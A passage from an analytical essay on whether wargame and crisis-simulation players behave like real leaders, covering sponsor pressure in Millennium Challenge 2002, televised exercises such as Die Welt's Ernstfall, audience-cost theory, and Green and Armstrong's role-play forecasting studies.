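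Even the people most worried about sponsors treat pleasing them as part of the job. The 2017 working group defined a valid wargame partly as one the sponsor accepts as valid, and one member, Gil Cardona of US European Command, called the sponsor "the key vote". The group advised directors to keep the design and play as consistent as possible with the sponsor's preconceptions, without letting those preconceptions drive either. It is hard to see how a director could do both when the preconceptions are wrong.

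All this is testimony, which is good evidence that these distortions occur, but nobody in these papers counts how often, so they could spoil one game in fifty or one in three. Weuve and colleagues say they began by remembering failed games and extrapolating from them, and that their approach is not strictly scientific. The papers are not independent, since Downes-Martin helped write all of them and Peter Perla worked on two. A game designer may also see interference where a general saw a sensible correction.

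### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns Millennium Challenge, an exercise that US Joint Forces Command ran for about three weeks in the summer of 2002 to try out new ways of fighting a fast war. It cost roughly 250 million dollars and involved more than 13,000 people, some in live field exercises and others in computer simulations. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the "Red" force, which represented a hostile state in the Persian Gulf. He and the organisers both gave their accounts in public.

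By Van Riper's account, he expected an American attack and struck first. His staff sent orders by motorcycle courier so the Americans could not intercept them. Red's missiles and small boats sank 16 warships, including an aircraft carrier. The control team put the ships back into play. It later made Red expose its air defences so the Americans could destroy them, and stopped Red from firing on aircraft bringing in troops. Van Riper gave up his command when he found that controllers were overruling his orders. He complained that an exercise meant to test the new ideas had become a script for confirming them.

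The Pentagon denied that anyone had rigged the exercise, arguing that thousands of troops were available only on fixed dates and would have had nothing to do if the war had ended in the first few days. General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that reviving the destroyed fleet gave the experiment another 13 days. Yet the command conceded in its own final report that controllers had restricted Red to the point that the ending was scripted and an American victory assured.

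Rubel's essay supports part of the official defence. He classes Millennium Challenge as a field exercise with some elements of a wargame, and he describes schedule pressure as a problem in nearly all military games, which have to finish on a set day whatever the players do. Refloating the ships is therefore easy to defend, as long as the report clearly records that they sank. The later restrictions are harder to excuse, because once Red had to expose its defences, an American success against them was no evidence that the new methods worked.

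The dispute is about pressure on the result, and neither account suggests that the players performed for an audience. Van Riper did not choose his moves to please the organisers. A wargame can still end as its sponsor hoped when a player acts independently, because the control team decides the outcome.

### Crises on television

Broadcast exercises have a much larger audience, and viewers know the players' names. In February 2010 the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, staged Cyber ShockWave, and CNN broadcast an edited version a few days later. Former officials played a president's advisers. Michael Chertoff, a former secretary of homeland security, played the national security adviser, and John Negroponte, a former director of national intelligence, played the secretary of state. In the scenario, a malicious program spread through smartphones, telephone networks failed, and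 then the power went out across much of the eastern United States.

The players had to advise an unseen president, and they spent much of the time arguing about whether the government could legally cut infected phones off from the network. The Bipartisan Policy Center announced afterwards that the exercise showed the country to be unprepared for cyber threats, and CNN called its programme *We Were Warned*. The players had struggled, but the organisers had chosen an attack that no existing law fitted well, and their partners included Symantec, which sells security software. The exercise exposed a real legal question, but it could not show how likely such an attack was, or that a serving cabinet with its own lawyers would have been as slow.

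The BBC's *World War Three: Inside the War Room* (2016) had former British officers, politicians and diplomats respond to a Russian-backed rising in eastern Latvia. According to LRT's *German wargaming ignores Baltic forces, sees Russia seize Suwalki Gap* (2026), Russian forces occupied a large part of the country in the scenario. The United States sent troops and joined Britain in trying to assemble a coalition, but much of Europe hesitated, and NATO did not invoke Article 5, its promise of collective defence. Latvian officials objected to the message that deterrence fails and local forces are powerless. The film appeared at about the same time as a RAND paper suggesting that Russia could overrun the Baltic states in days, so commentators soon discussed the drama and the analytic study as part of the same argument.

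### Ernstfall

The most thoroughly documented recent example is *Ernstfall* (roughly "the real emergency"), a war game that the German newspaper Die Welt staged with the German Wargaming Center at the armed forces' university in Hamburg. *Russia Attacks a NATO Country in a War Game* (Drüten, 2026) is a detailed account by one of the organisers, the newspaper's security correspondent. The game was played on a single day, 1 December 2025, and represented three days in October 2026. *He played Putin and broke NATO in three days* (Meduza, 2026) adds the rules. Nine players formed the German government and three the Kremlin, in separate rooms. Another four played the American secretary of state, the Polish prime minister and the heads of NATO and the European Commission. Both sides gave orders at the same time in each round, and referees used a rulebook to settle the results.

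The players were mostly former officials and security experts. Peter Tauber, a former general secretary of Germany's Christian Democrats, played the chancellor, and Alexander Gabuev, a Russian scholar living in exile, played President Putin. The players had no script, according to Militarnyi's *German Simulation of Russian Attack on Lithuania Reveals Partial Occupation of Country*.

Russia claimed that people in Kaliningrad, its territory on the Baltic, were going hungry, and demanded a humanitarian corridor through Lithuania. Its troops then seized the corridor and the city of Marijampolė. The American secretary of state refused to discuss Article 5. The German team tightened sanctions, turned back Russian oil tankers and declared a constitutional state of tension, which allows conscription and which no real German government has ever declared. It ended by offering to lead a European force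 of up to 5,000 soldiers around the corridor to stop the Russians from going further, but nobody attacked the corridor itself.

Die Welt released the results in early February 2026, days before the Munich Security Conference, where they became a reference point, according to the trade website Defence Matters. Listeners could hear the game being played in a five-part podcast by Beckermann and Drüten, also called *Ernstfall*. The newspaper later issued the podcast in English because of the international debate. When reporters asked NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, about the game, he promised that the reaction to any attack would be "devastating".

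Many of those who cited the result treated it as a finding about governments. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in ERR News' *German wargame simulating Baltic attack dismissed as 'insulting' and 'nonsense'* (2026), wrote that Russia had managed to "destroy the credibility of NATO and establish domination over the Baltics" with some 15,000 troops. Euromaidan Press used the forecast as a headline, *Wargame reveals Germany would freeze as Russia seizes Lithuanian territory*. In the podcast *Is NATO Misreading Putin's Risk Appetite?*, Gabuev, Drüten and Verbovszky (2026) discussed the game's policy implications, and the podcast's description claims that the game "lays bare" how Russia could attack. Foreign Policy's *I Was the Russian Commander in a War Game* (2026), apparently an essay by another member of the Russian team, moves from its author's victory to a warning that Europe will be in most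 danger once the fighting in Ukraine stops.

Drüten was more careful in places. She wrote that the game left open whether a Russian advance would succeed, and that its aim was to expose German decision-making habits. She told critics on social media that the game examined German choices on the assumption that NATO was politically paralysed. American reluctance was therefore close to a premise, although the Wall Street Journal's summary listed it among the results. Her article still ends with the general lesson that deterrence fails long before anyone escalates, which one game cannot establish.

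The organisers' choice of roles also mattered, because nobody played Lithuania. Its armed forces say they have more than 20,000 soldiers on active duty, over twice as many in reserve, and no need to wait for a decision from NATO, but in the game they were overwhelmed. A retired Lithuanian colonel, Gintaras Bagdonas, called the scenario "nonsense", and LRT quotes the defence analyst Decker Eveleth as saying the event was "organised for a newspaper to prove a point". Drüten answers that modelling Lithuania's response would have needed a separate game. That is reasonable for a study of German decisions, but without that response the game can't support conclusions about how easily Russia could take the corridor.

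### Playing to the listeners

It is unclear whether the recording changed what the players did. The German team was bold in its political decisions. Joseph Verbovszky, who helped to run the game, said that the team "achieved far more than reality would likely allow". Declaring a state of tension, for instance, requires a two-thirds vote in the German parliament, which is easier to get in a game. But the team was cautious about using force. Its members may have been afraid of sounding reckless to German listeners, or they may have thought it unwise to fight Russia without American help. Gabuev, in character, suggested that the German government only wanted "to show they're doing something", which could equally be true of a team that knew it was being recorded.

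The German players also had more reason than the Russian players to worry about how they looked to the audience. The invasion of Ukraine drove Gabuev into exile, so few people would think worse of him for playing Putin ruthlessly. His role gave him an excuse, as the dice did for Adler. A former German politician playing the chancellor is much closer to speaking as himself, and the audience may remember what he said. If the audience restrained the Germans and freed the Russians, it would have made a Russian success in the game more likely.

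A simpler explanation is that the Russian team was better prepared. Gabuev told Meduza that one of his teammates had written 12 pages on Russian doctrine and possible operations, and that the Germans were reacting throughout. One of the Germans said afterwards that it was a good thing the real Russians didn't prepare so thoroughly. Gabuev also thinks that real European governments would probably have had intelligence reports and reacted sooner. The organisers could have learned more about the effect of the recording by running the same scenario behind closed doors with a second set of players.

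### Do former officials speak more freely?

Organisers of public exercises rely on retired people, and there is a good argument for this. A former minister knows how the office works but has no superior to please or promotion to wait for. Van Riper, who was retired, could walk away from his command and complain about it, which a serving general would have found much harder. Evidence from the Federal Reserve also gives the argument some support, since long-serving members changed less than newcomers after meeting transcripts were published.

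But retirement removes only some of the pressures. Former officials often live by their reputations, as commentators, advisers or heads of institutes, and a televised crisis is an opportunity for them. Members of the Russian team in Ernstfall later wrote about it for large audiences. The Wall Street Journal reported that the other players included lawmakers, who still had positions to protect. Retirement also doesn't make people respect the rules, as shown by the three-star officer who redesigned a game from inside it.

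Former officials may also be poor substitutes for serving ones because they face fewer constraints. A serving chancellor has to keep a coalition together and face the families of soldiers, and those constraints shape what governments do. A retired politician can ignore them and say what Germany ought to do. That opinion may be more honest than what a serving minister would say in public, but a worse guide to what the minister would decide.

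## Do real leaders also choose with an audience in mind?

The strongest reply to the charge that players perform is that real leaders also decide in front of people who judge them, including voters, rivals, colleagues and eventually historians, so an exercise without any audience would leave out part of the job. A serving chancellor, for example, has an audience of coalition partners and voters whom a retired politician can ignore. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) quotes a recording from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, made the day after President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba on television. His brother Robert, the attorney general, told him there had been no choice, because he would otherwise have faced impeachment. "I woulda been impeached," the president agreed.

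A player in Kennedy's role should worry about the scenario's Congress too, but imaginary senators are easy to ignore, and the other players may make that worry easier to feel. Defending a retreat to colleagues is uncomfortable, as defending it to the country would be. If the organiser removed that discomfort, players might make choices that no leader could get away with. The reply works if audiences constrain leaders and if the people in the room reward the same choices as the leader's audience would.

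### The price of backing down

Political scientists have studied the constraint on leaders mainly through audience costs, the domestic political damage a leader suffers for making a public threat and then backing down. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis in which two leaders choose at each moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. It assumes that backing down does a leader more harm the longer the public confrontation has lasted. The model addresses an old problem in diplomacy, which is that every government has a reason to exaggerate its resolve, so rivals tend to discount what it says. Rivals have more reason to believe a threat if abandoning it would harm the leader who made it.

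Suppose two countries dispute an island that one of them holds. The challenger's leader values dropping the matter at 0 and a war at −5. The other leader would lose 4 by giving up the island and 6 by fighting. These numbers are invented. The table follows the challenger's leader as the crisis becomes more public.

| Stage | Backing down | Fighting | Choice if the rival refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
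| No threat yet | 0 | −5 | Back down |
| After a threatening speech | −2 | −5 | Back down |
| After sending the fleet | −8 | −5 | Fight |

The rival can safely ignore the speech, because the challenger would still rather retreat than fight. Once the fleet has sailed and the country is watching, retreat is worse than war for the challenger. The rival then gives up the island and loses 4, because fighting would mean losing 6.

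Audience costs also discourage bluffing. A leader who valued war at −20 would still back down after sending the fleet, and would lose 8 by doing so. Such a leader does better to keep quiet, so sending the fleet is evidence that a leader is more willing to fight. But audience costs can also lead to war. If the rival has made speeches too, and giving up the island now means a loss of 7 instead of 4, the rival also prefers to fight. Neither will then back down, although the challenger would have let the matter drop at the start.

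If Fearon is right, a player with no audience will back down too easily, because no one will punish the retreat. But his model assumes that the public punishes a retreat without explaining why, as Slantchev points out in *Audience Costs Theory and Its Audiences*. The popular conclusion that democracies make more believable threats also requires the further assumption that democratic leaders face a greater penalty for backing down.

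### Would voters punish an empty threat?

In 2007, Michael Tomz tested the theory that the public punishes leaders who back down from threats by asking people to judge hypothetical presidents. Respondents disapproved of presidents who failed to carry out a threat, even after Tomz accounted for their own views on the policy. They disapproved more strongly when the president had made a show of force than when he had only spoken. The reasons they gave tended to be inconsistency, lost credibility and general incompetence, as the theory predicts.

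Snyder and Borghard doubt that these survey findings carry over to real politics, because a survey draws respondents' attention directly to the broken threat and news coverage may not. They also cite experiments by Levendusky and Horowitz in which audience costs were much smaller when the president could point to new information that made retreat sensible.

Later work suggests that the original surveys measured more than one kind of disapproval. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Two Types of Audience Costs?*, argue that audiences penalise leaders both for inconsistency and for threatening force at all. Comparing a president who threatens and then retreats with one who stays out of the dispute combines the two penalties. Casler and Clark (2021), in *Trade Rage*, found that Americans disapproved of a president who threatened to raise tariffs but generally supported backing down, apparently because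 they did not want to pay higher prices. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019), drawing on a study co-written with Nicholas Sambanis, reports that the public cares more about whether a leader seems competent than about how well the leader protects the nation's reputation, and that earlier research overestimated audience costs.

All these respondents were judging imaginary leaders at no cost to themselves, so the surveys have some of the same weaknesses as policy simulations.

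### Empty threats in real crises

Snyder and Borghard therefore looked at crises since 1945 in which democracies threatened authoritarian states. They picked the ones where audience costs should have been easiest to find, but found hardly any.

Suez is their clearest example. In October 1956 Britain and France demanded that Egypt let their forces temporarily occupy positions along the Suez Canal, and gave it 12 hours to comply. When Egypt refused, they bombed its airfields and landed a small force, then stopped within days under American financial pressure. Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, had failed to carry out an unmistakable ultimatum, yet a few days after the ceasefire 53 per cent of the British public agreed with the way he had handled the crisis. He resigned in January, for health reasons, and his party increased its majority at the next election. In September, before the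 ultimatum, 49 per cent had opposed sending one and 34 per cent had supported it. Many voters had disliked the threat, so they had little reason to punish Eden for backing down.

American voters punished President Carter over the diplomats whom Iranian students took hostage in November 1979. In April 1980 he warned that military action might be the only step left. A week later he called off a rescue mission before it reached the hostages, and he never used force again. But 60 per cent of Americans had already said in March that he should have taken stronger action. Snyder and Borghard found no direct complaints that his actions had fallen short of his threats, although pollsters never asked about that.

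They accept that audience costs played some part in the Cuban crisis. Kennedy had publicly warned the Soviet Union in September against putting offensive missiles in Cuba, and when he learned that it had done so, he told his advisers that he should have said "that we don't care". But 70 per cent of the public had already wanted tougher action against Cuba before news of the missiles broke, and pressure from hawks had helped produce the warning. Kennedy would have been in trouble for accepting the missiles even if he had never warned against them.

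The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012, after studying great-power crises between 1875 and 1962 that involved at least one democracy and ended without war. According to Slantchev's summary, he argued that democratic leaders do not create audience costs on purpose, that their opponents ignore such costs when they arise, and that other factors explain the outcomes better.

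Slantchev objects that leaders who carefully keep their threats vague act as if they fear the consequences of breaking clear ones. He also cites one of Trachtenberg's own cases, the 1911 dispute over Morocco, in which the German foreign minister stirred up nationalist feeling and the government suffered serious political damage when it accepted a settlement that looked humiliating. Slantchev adds that a public can punish a leader for abandoning a policy it supports, even if it doesn't care about consistency, and that leaders often create that support themselves. His version of audience costs is close to what Snyder and Borghard found in the Iranian case, though they would call it a disagreement about policy.

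If the theory is true, punished retreats will also be hard to find, because leaders who expect punishment will avoid empty threats. Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, share the critics' doubts about the theory but think historical case studies are a poor way to test it. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, tried to avoid this problem by estimating each country's audience costs with a statistical model, without using democracy as a proxy. They found that higher audience costs make a country more willing to start disputes, because it can commit to standing firm. But they also discourage others from challenging it, and by their estimate the world would be more peaceful if audience costs were larger. A free press, rules for appointing and removing the executive, and historical rivalries affected the size of these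 costs.

The history is good evidence that voters rarely punish a leader for inconsistency alone, but it doesn't show that leaders ignore voters. Carter was under public pressure to act, and Kennedy and his advisers discussed domestic politics from the first day of their deliberations. The claim that leaders choose with an audience in mind still holds despite the objections, but the audience seems to judge leaders more on the policy and its results than on whether they kept to a threat.

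### In public and behind closed doors

Leaders also say different things to different audiences, and the differences can be large even on nuclear weapons. In 1955, while communist China was shelling islands held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan, President Eisenhower said in public that the United States would use tactical atomic weapons to defend them "just as you would use a bullet or anything else". The remark caused protests at home and abroad. But in March he told his national security team that a war over the islands would be "undesirable", and he sent an admiral to ask the Nationalist leader, Chiang Kai-shek, to withdraw his troops. Someone who knew only the public statement would have badly misjudged what Eisenhower was prepared to do.

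In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, an article mainly about language models that play wargames, Panda and Reddie (2026) write that official nuclear statements systematically overstate willingness to use the weapons, because deterrence works only if adversaries believe the threat. In private, officials and experts often discuss how credible those threats really are. Panda and Reddie add that wargame data lean the same way as the public statements, but they call this evidence anecdotal. Their view fits Schneider and colleagues' crisis game, in which far more teams put their nuclear forces on alert than used them. An alert shows resolve and can be reversed, so players can order one without being ready to go further. Pauly's games support this view less, because the officials in them hardly ever used nuclear weapons.

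Private statements are not always more honest than public ones. *Audience Costs and the Vietnam War* (McAllister, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2014) discusses whether Kennedy meant to leave Vietnam. In 1963 he insisted publicly that the United States would not withdraw and let the communists win. Roger Hilsman, a State Department official, later said Kennedy had told him privately that he did not expect victory and intended to withdraw. Michael Forrestal, another adviser, recalled Kennedy saying on the day before his assassination that he wanted a thorough review of the policy, including whether Americans should be there at all.

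Noam Chomsky has argued that Kennedy meant what he said in public, because a president who planned to withdraw would not have made withdrawal harder by talking that way. Trachtenberg replies that there is too much evidence of private doubt to dismiss, though he accepts that some of it is weak. Two senators who opposed the war, Mike Mansfield and Wayne Morse, said Kennedy had privately agreed with them, but he may have told them what they wanted to hear. Some other accounts date from after the war became unpopular, when Kennedy's friends had reason to remember him as a sceptic. Richard Betts, one of the commentators, was only "half convinced" that Kennedy was ready to accept defeat.

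Governments can keep some decisions from the public. Kennedy ended the Cuban missile crisis partly by secretly promising to remove American missiles from Turkey, and he was determined to keep the promise private because allies might otherwise think the United States an unreliable protector. A player can order a secret deal within the story, but teammates and the analyst taking notes will hear the order. If the others think such a deal is shameful, the player may never propose it. An exercise in front of journalists is therefore better evidence of what a government would announce than of what it would accept privately.

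### When the room and the story reward different choices

The people in the room are a good substitute for the character's audience only if both would reward the same choices. The earlier example of the official and the AI model can be extended to include the scenario audience. Let *m* be how good the player thinks an option is on its merits, *S* the approval or disapproval of the scenario audience, and *R* that of the real audience. As before, λ is the weight that imaginary things carry for the player. In office the leader judges the option by

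m + S

and in the exercise the player judges it by

λ(m + S) + R

The scenario audience gets the same discount as the rest of the story because invented voters cannot remove anyone from office. Suppose the player slightly favours the option on its merits (*m* = 2), each audience adds or subtracts 4, and λ is 0.1. The leader or player chooses the option if the total is positive.

| Real audience | Scenario audience | Example | In office | In the exercise |
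|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | Joining sanctions against an invader, in a room of diplomats | +6, chosen | +4.6, chosen |
| Approves | Disapproves | Switching off a popular AI service for safety checks, in a room of AI safety researchers | −2, rejected | +3.8, chosen |
| Disapproves | Approves | Withdrawing from an unpopular war, in a room of serving officers | +6, chosen | −3.4, rejected |
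| Disapproves | Disapproves | Trading away an ally's territory for peace, in a room of diplomats | −2, rejected | −4.2, rejected |

The exercise gives the wrong answer when the audiences disagree. The AI safety researchers would conclude that a president is ready to switch off a service that millions of voters use, and the officers would conclude that a government will keep fighting a war it is about to leave. Greater immersion would help the officers, because their player would choose withdrawal once λ passed two-thirds. It would not help the researchers, because even if the story counted as much as real life, the room's approval would outweigh the voters' anger and the player would still switch the service off.

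Even when the two audiences agree, a player may not choose as a real leader would. Leaders sometimes defy their voters on matters they think are important enough. If the player in the last row believed strongly in the trade (*m* = 10), the leader in office would go ahead despite the public, with a total of +6, but the player in the exercise would still reject it, at −3.4. So even when the room closely resembles the character's audience, players will defer to it more than a real leader would.

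This limits how far the reply can defend any particular exercise. The reply works best for a public event whose viewers resemble the character's voters. German listeners to *Ernstfall* were roughly the people a real chancellor would have to face, which counts in its favour as a study of what a chancellor would dare to say. Most exercises take place among specialists, who differ from the public in what they know and admire. An organiser can ask players beforehand which options their colleagues would respect, but it is harder to find out what the scenario's voters would reward, as the dispute over audience costs shows. A control team that makes invented voters turn on every leader who backs down is applying a theory that the British public's reaction after Suez did not support.

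## Do role-players' choices match those of real decision-makers?

These pressures would matter little if players chose what the people they represent would choose. Researchers can test this by having people act out a real conflict without telling them which one it is, then comparing their decision with what happened. Few have tried, and most of the results come from Kesten Green, a New Zealand researcher, and J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting specialist at the Wharton School. They wanted to predict decisions rather than study audiences, but their tests also roughly measure how closely role-players' choices match real ones.

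### Acting out disguised conflicts

In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) used six real conflicts, four of which Armstrong had already tested. In one, Dutch artists occupied a museum to demand government support. In another, the managers of a steel company argued over whether to buy one new plant, two or none. The role-players were mostly university students. They read about their role and then about the conflict, and in Green's own sessions they put on name badges and introduced themselves in character. They negotiated until they reached a decision or ran out of time, and chose the result from a list of possible decisions. Those who ran out of time chose what they thought would have happened next.

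Other participants read the same material and picked the decision they thought most likely. Green also e-mailed the material to several hundred game theorists, who study strategic choice mathematically, and 21 of them made predictions. The role-players matched the real decision 64 per cent of the time, the game theorists 37 per cent and the people using their own judgement 28 per cent. Picking from the lists at random would have been right 27 per cent of the time.

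Some commentators suggested that the original six conflicts did not suit game theory. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, therefore added three of the kinds that game theorists had written about: an employee's grievance over her pay grade, a takeover battle between two American telephone companies, and a 1975 dispute in which Iraq and Syria came close to war over the water of the Euphrates. He also dropped one of the original six because the opposing sides never met in it. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the remaining eight.

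| Conflict | Chance | Own judgement | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' occupation | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Euphrates water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
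| Nurses' strike | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The role-players did better in all eight. In seven of the conflicts, the most common decision among the groups matched the real one. The exception was the artists' occupation, where most groups had the government make a smaller concession than it really made. Any single group still had nearly a four in ten chance of being wrong, and most organisers run an exercise only once. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, recommends about ten sessions, half of them with a second description of the situation in case the wording of the first affects what players do.

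It is tempting to read 62 per cent as meaning that players behave like real decision-makers about three-fifths of the time, but the figure cannot be read that way. Each conflict happened only once, and it might have gone differently. Suppose, as an invented example, that the parties to a dispute would settle in seven out of ten reruns of history and strike in the other three, and that role-players imitate them perfectly. The chance that one group's decision matches the one real outcome is then

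0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

A perfect imitation would therefore score 58 per cent on average, while groups that always settled would score 70 despite being a worse imitation. A score of around 60 per cent could come from players who closely resemble people whose choices vary, or from players who only loosely resemble people whose choices are predictable.

### Thinking about a role and playing it

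Players in these tests had read a description of their role, which gave them more information than an outsider usually has. To check whether this explained their success, Armstrong gave the role descriptions to 48 pairs of people and asked them to discuss the conflict from the decision-makers' point of view before making a prediction. These pairs did no better than pairs who had not seen the descriptions.

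Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role thinking*, repeated this on a larger scale. They asked people to imagine themselves as each side in nine conflicts and predict the decisions. According to the working version, 103 students were right 33 per cent of the time and 27 postgraduate students at a naval school 31 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for chance. Groups of novices who acted out the same conflicts with one another were right 60 per cent of the time. The gain therefore seems to come from dealing with someone who wants something different, which fits Schelling's case for separate teams.

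The other players are also an audience, and in these tests their company seems to have brought choices closer to reality on balance. The clearest example is Armstrong's Panalba case, which Green later dropped. Players took the roles of directors of the drug company Upjohn after a panel of scientists had unanimously recommended taking its drug Panalba off the market. Of 83 groups in 12 countries, none withdrew the drug, and 76 per cent chose to go on selling it and to fight the ban, as Upjohn did. When Armstrong asked 71 people what they would do as individuals, with no role, 2 per cent chose that option.

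Brief and colleagues separated the effect of the role from the effect of the meeting. They asked 44 people to imagine that they were directors who could not attend and had to send in a vote, and 39 per cent voted to withdraw the drug. When participants met as a board, no board withdrew it. Perhaps people in the meeting felt they owed loyalty to the company, or did not want to be the director who cost it money. A real director would feel the same pressures. An audience in the room helps when the players reward roughly what a real boardroom would reward, as they did here.

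The Panalba case is weaker evidence than it appears. Armstrong made up some details to emphasize how extreme the company's position was, and such details give players a clearer idea of what the role demands. Upjohn also refused to answer his questions. Game theorists did better on Panalba than the role-players did, at 84 per cent, so people could predict the decision without acting it out.

### Pretence and belief

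Some older experiments compared people who knew they were pretending with people who thought the situation was real. In Stanley Milgram's study of obedience, volunteers believed they were giving electric shocks to another person, and 65 per cent obeyed every instruction to continue. Milgram had asked 14 psychology students to predict this figure, and they said 1 per cent. When Don Mixon had 30 people act out the experiment, 80 per cent obeyed every instruction. According to Armstrong, role-players came close to the original results in six of seven attempts to repeat classic psychology experiments like this one.

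Kerr and colleagues ran a similar experiment with juries. Some jurors believed their verdict would decide a university misconduct case, and others knew it would not be used. Only one of 12 juries in the first group found the accused guilty, and none in the second did, although about half the jurors in the second group had thought the accused guilty before discussing the case. Guilty verdicts were so rare in both groups that the experiment could hardly have detected a moderate effect of believing the case was real.

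These comparisons suggest that people can reproduce ordinary social behaviour, such as obeying an authority or giving way to a group, without believing in the situation. They do not cover choices where the person stands to lose something valuable, for which Holt and Laury found a large difference between real and imaginary stakes. Armstrong also cites, as evidence for role-playing, a study by Orne and colleagues in which observers could not tell hypnotised people from people pretending to be hypnotised. That shows pretence can be convincing, so organisers have reason not to rely on their own impression that the players were sincere.

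### Weak points in the forecasting tests

Green acknowledges that eight conflicts are a small sample and that nobody can show they are typical. He and Armstrong chose most of them after the events, when researchers may be drawn to cases with surprising endings. Experts do badly on such cases, so choosing them would make any method that does not depend on expert opinion look better than it is. Green checked for this by comparing the four conflicts that game theorists found easiest with the four they found hardest. Role-play cut the error by about the same amount in both groups (49 and 45 per cent). This is somewhat reassuring, but all eight conflicts could still be unusual in the same way.

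Someone describing a past conflict knows how it ended and almost inevitably knows which facts turned out to matter. For six of the eight conflicts, the list of possible decisions was also drawn up afterwards. The football dispute is the best exception. Armstrong based the description on press reports from February 1982, before negotiations began, and a newspaper printed his prediction of a strike in July, before the players walked out. That case provides ten role-play forecasts. Later, 88 per cent of the game theorists also expected a strike, though they disagreed about how long it would last.

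Scoring also involved judgement. Five people rated how closely each listed decision matched what had really happened, and they agreed only modestly. In three conflicts, most of them thought no option fully matched the real outcome. When Green used their ratings instead of strict right-or-wrong scoring, role-play still did best, with an average usefulness of 6.6 out of 10, against 4.3 for the game theorists and 4.1 for random choice.

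The people who ran the tests were also the main advocates of role-playing. Armstrong supplied much of the data for the 2002 study, then argued in a commentary, *Assessing Game Theory* (2002), that the study's biases had favoured game theory and that role-playing's true advantage was probably larger. He also told business readers in a Knowledge at Wharton article that role-playing gives the most accurate predictions in conflicts. Nothing suggests that he or Green tilted the results, and Green published the conflict materials so that others could use them. But tests by an independent team that chose its own conflicts would be much better evidence than further tests by the same two people.

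The most important weakness here is that the players had little reason to perform for outsiders. They were mostly students who knew they would stay anonymous, while the game theorists expected to see their names in print. No superior was present, no sponsor wanted a particular answer, and nobody's career depended on looking tough or prudent. The results therefore show what role-play can do in close to the best conditions an organiser could hope for, and a minister playing a minister in front of officials could do worse.

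Most of the conflicts had two sides. Armstrong thinks role-play loses its advantage as the number of parties grows. He cites the mock conventions at Washington and Lee University, where students played the delegates who choose a party's presidential candidate. From 1908 to 1984 they picked the right candidate 13 times out of 18. In the 12 contests with opinion polls, students and polls were each right eight times. A crisis exercise with several governments, companies and international bodies is closer to a convention than to a pay dispute.

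### Replaying July 1914

In an earlier project, at Northwestern University in the summer of 1961, Charles and Margaret Hermann tried to reproduce a whole crisis, the weeks before the First World War. They used the Inter-Nation Simulation, an exercise in which people run invented countries. *An Attempt to Simulate the Outbreak of World War I* (Hermann and Hermann, 1967) describes two trial runs in which students played leading officials in five countries and received disguised versions of the real diplomatic messages.

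The Hermanns also tried to match the players to the leaders. They chose to portray the people who had influenced policy, whatever their title. For France they included Philippe Berthelot, an official who ran the foreign ministry in July 1914 while the president and premier were away in Russia. For Austria-Hungary they preferred General Conrad to the emperor, who was old, ill and less well documented. They then estimated each leader's personality from written sources, using categories from standard psychological tests.

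The matching was rough. The Hermanns had only small samples of material for each man, did not check whether a second reader would have found the same traits, and called the results tentative. The disguise was also imperfect. Some players said the situation resembled 1914, and a messenger seems to have pointed out the likeness to several of them near the end of one run. A player who recognises July 1914 knows how the crisis ended, which is a strong hint about what the organisers expect.

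The Hermanns cautioned that two runs could only illustrate the technique, and that they were examining a way to evaluate simulations rather than validating this one. More runs would have helped, but there would still have been only one historical outcome to compare them with. In late July 1914, Russia ordered general mobilisation, cancelled it, and ordered it again the next day. A group of students who cancelled mobilisation and did not order it again might have been as faithful to the real leaders as a group that went to war.

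One response to this problem is to compare patterns of behavior instead of final choices. The Hermanns and other researchers of the time coded how much hostility the messages expressed, in the simulations and in the documents of 1914, and tested whether it was related to other features of the situation in the same way in both. This gives many observations instead of one. But players could be hostile in the same circumstances as the real decision-makers and still make a different final choice, and sponsors usually want to know the final choice.

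### Does it have to be the real leaders?

Most exercises use players without experience of office, which is a problem if only people with that experience choose as leaders do. Armstrong thinks players should resemble the people they represent, but he found little evidence that the resemblance matters much. He cites Mandel's review of political role-playing, which concluded that experts and novices produced similar results.

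In Green's steel case, eight groups had a volunteer "natural leader" as chairman and people good with numbers in the financial roles, while nine groups had roles assigned at random. Five groups of each kind reached the real decision. For the nurses' strike, Green recruited two groups of people with relevant experience, including union negotiators, managers and mediators. Neither had reached agreement when he stopped them after an hour and a half, though the settlement each group expected matched the real one. Most of the student groups finished in under an hour. Two groups are too few to prove much, but the difference is plausible because experienced negotiators know that holding out can win better terms. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, found that expertise did not appear to improve accuracy, contrary to what experts themselves expected.

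Political scientists have tested this question with larger samples by giving the same experiment to members of the public and to political elites, such as legislators and officials. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Joshua Kertzer brought together 162 treatment effects from such pairs, each measuring how much a change in the scenario altered people's answers. He concluded that political scientists overstate how differently elites and the public make decisions. He also examined 43 years of foreign policy surveys and found that many gaps in opinion reflected the make-up of the two groups, such as their education, rather than special expertise.

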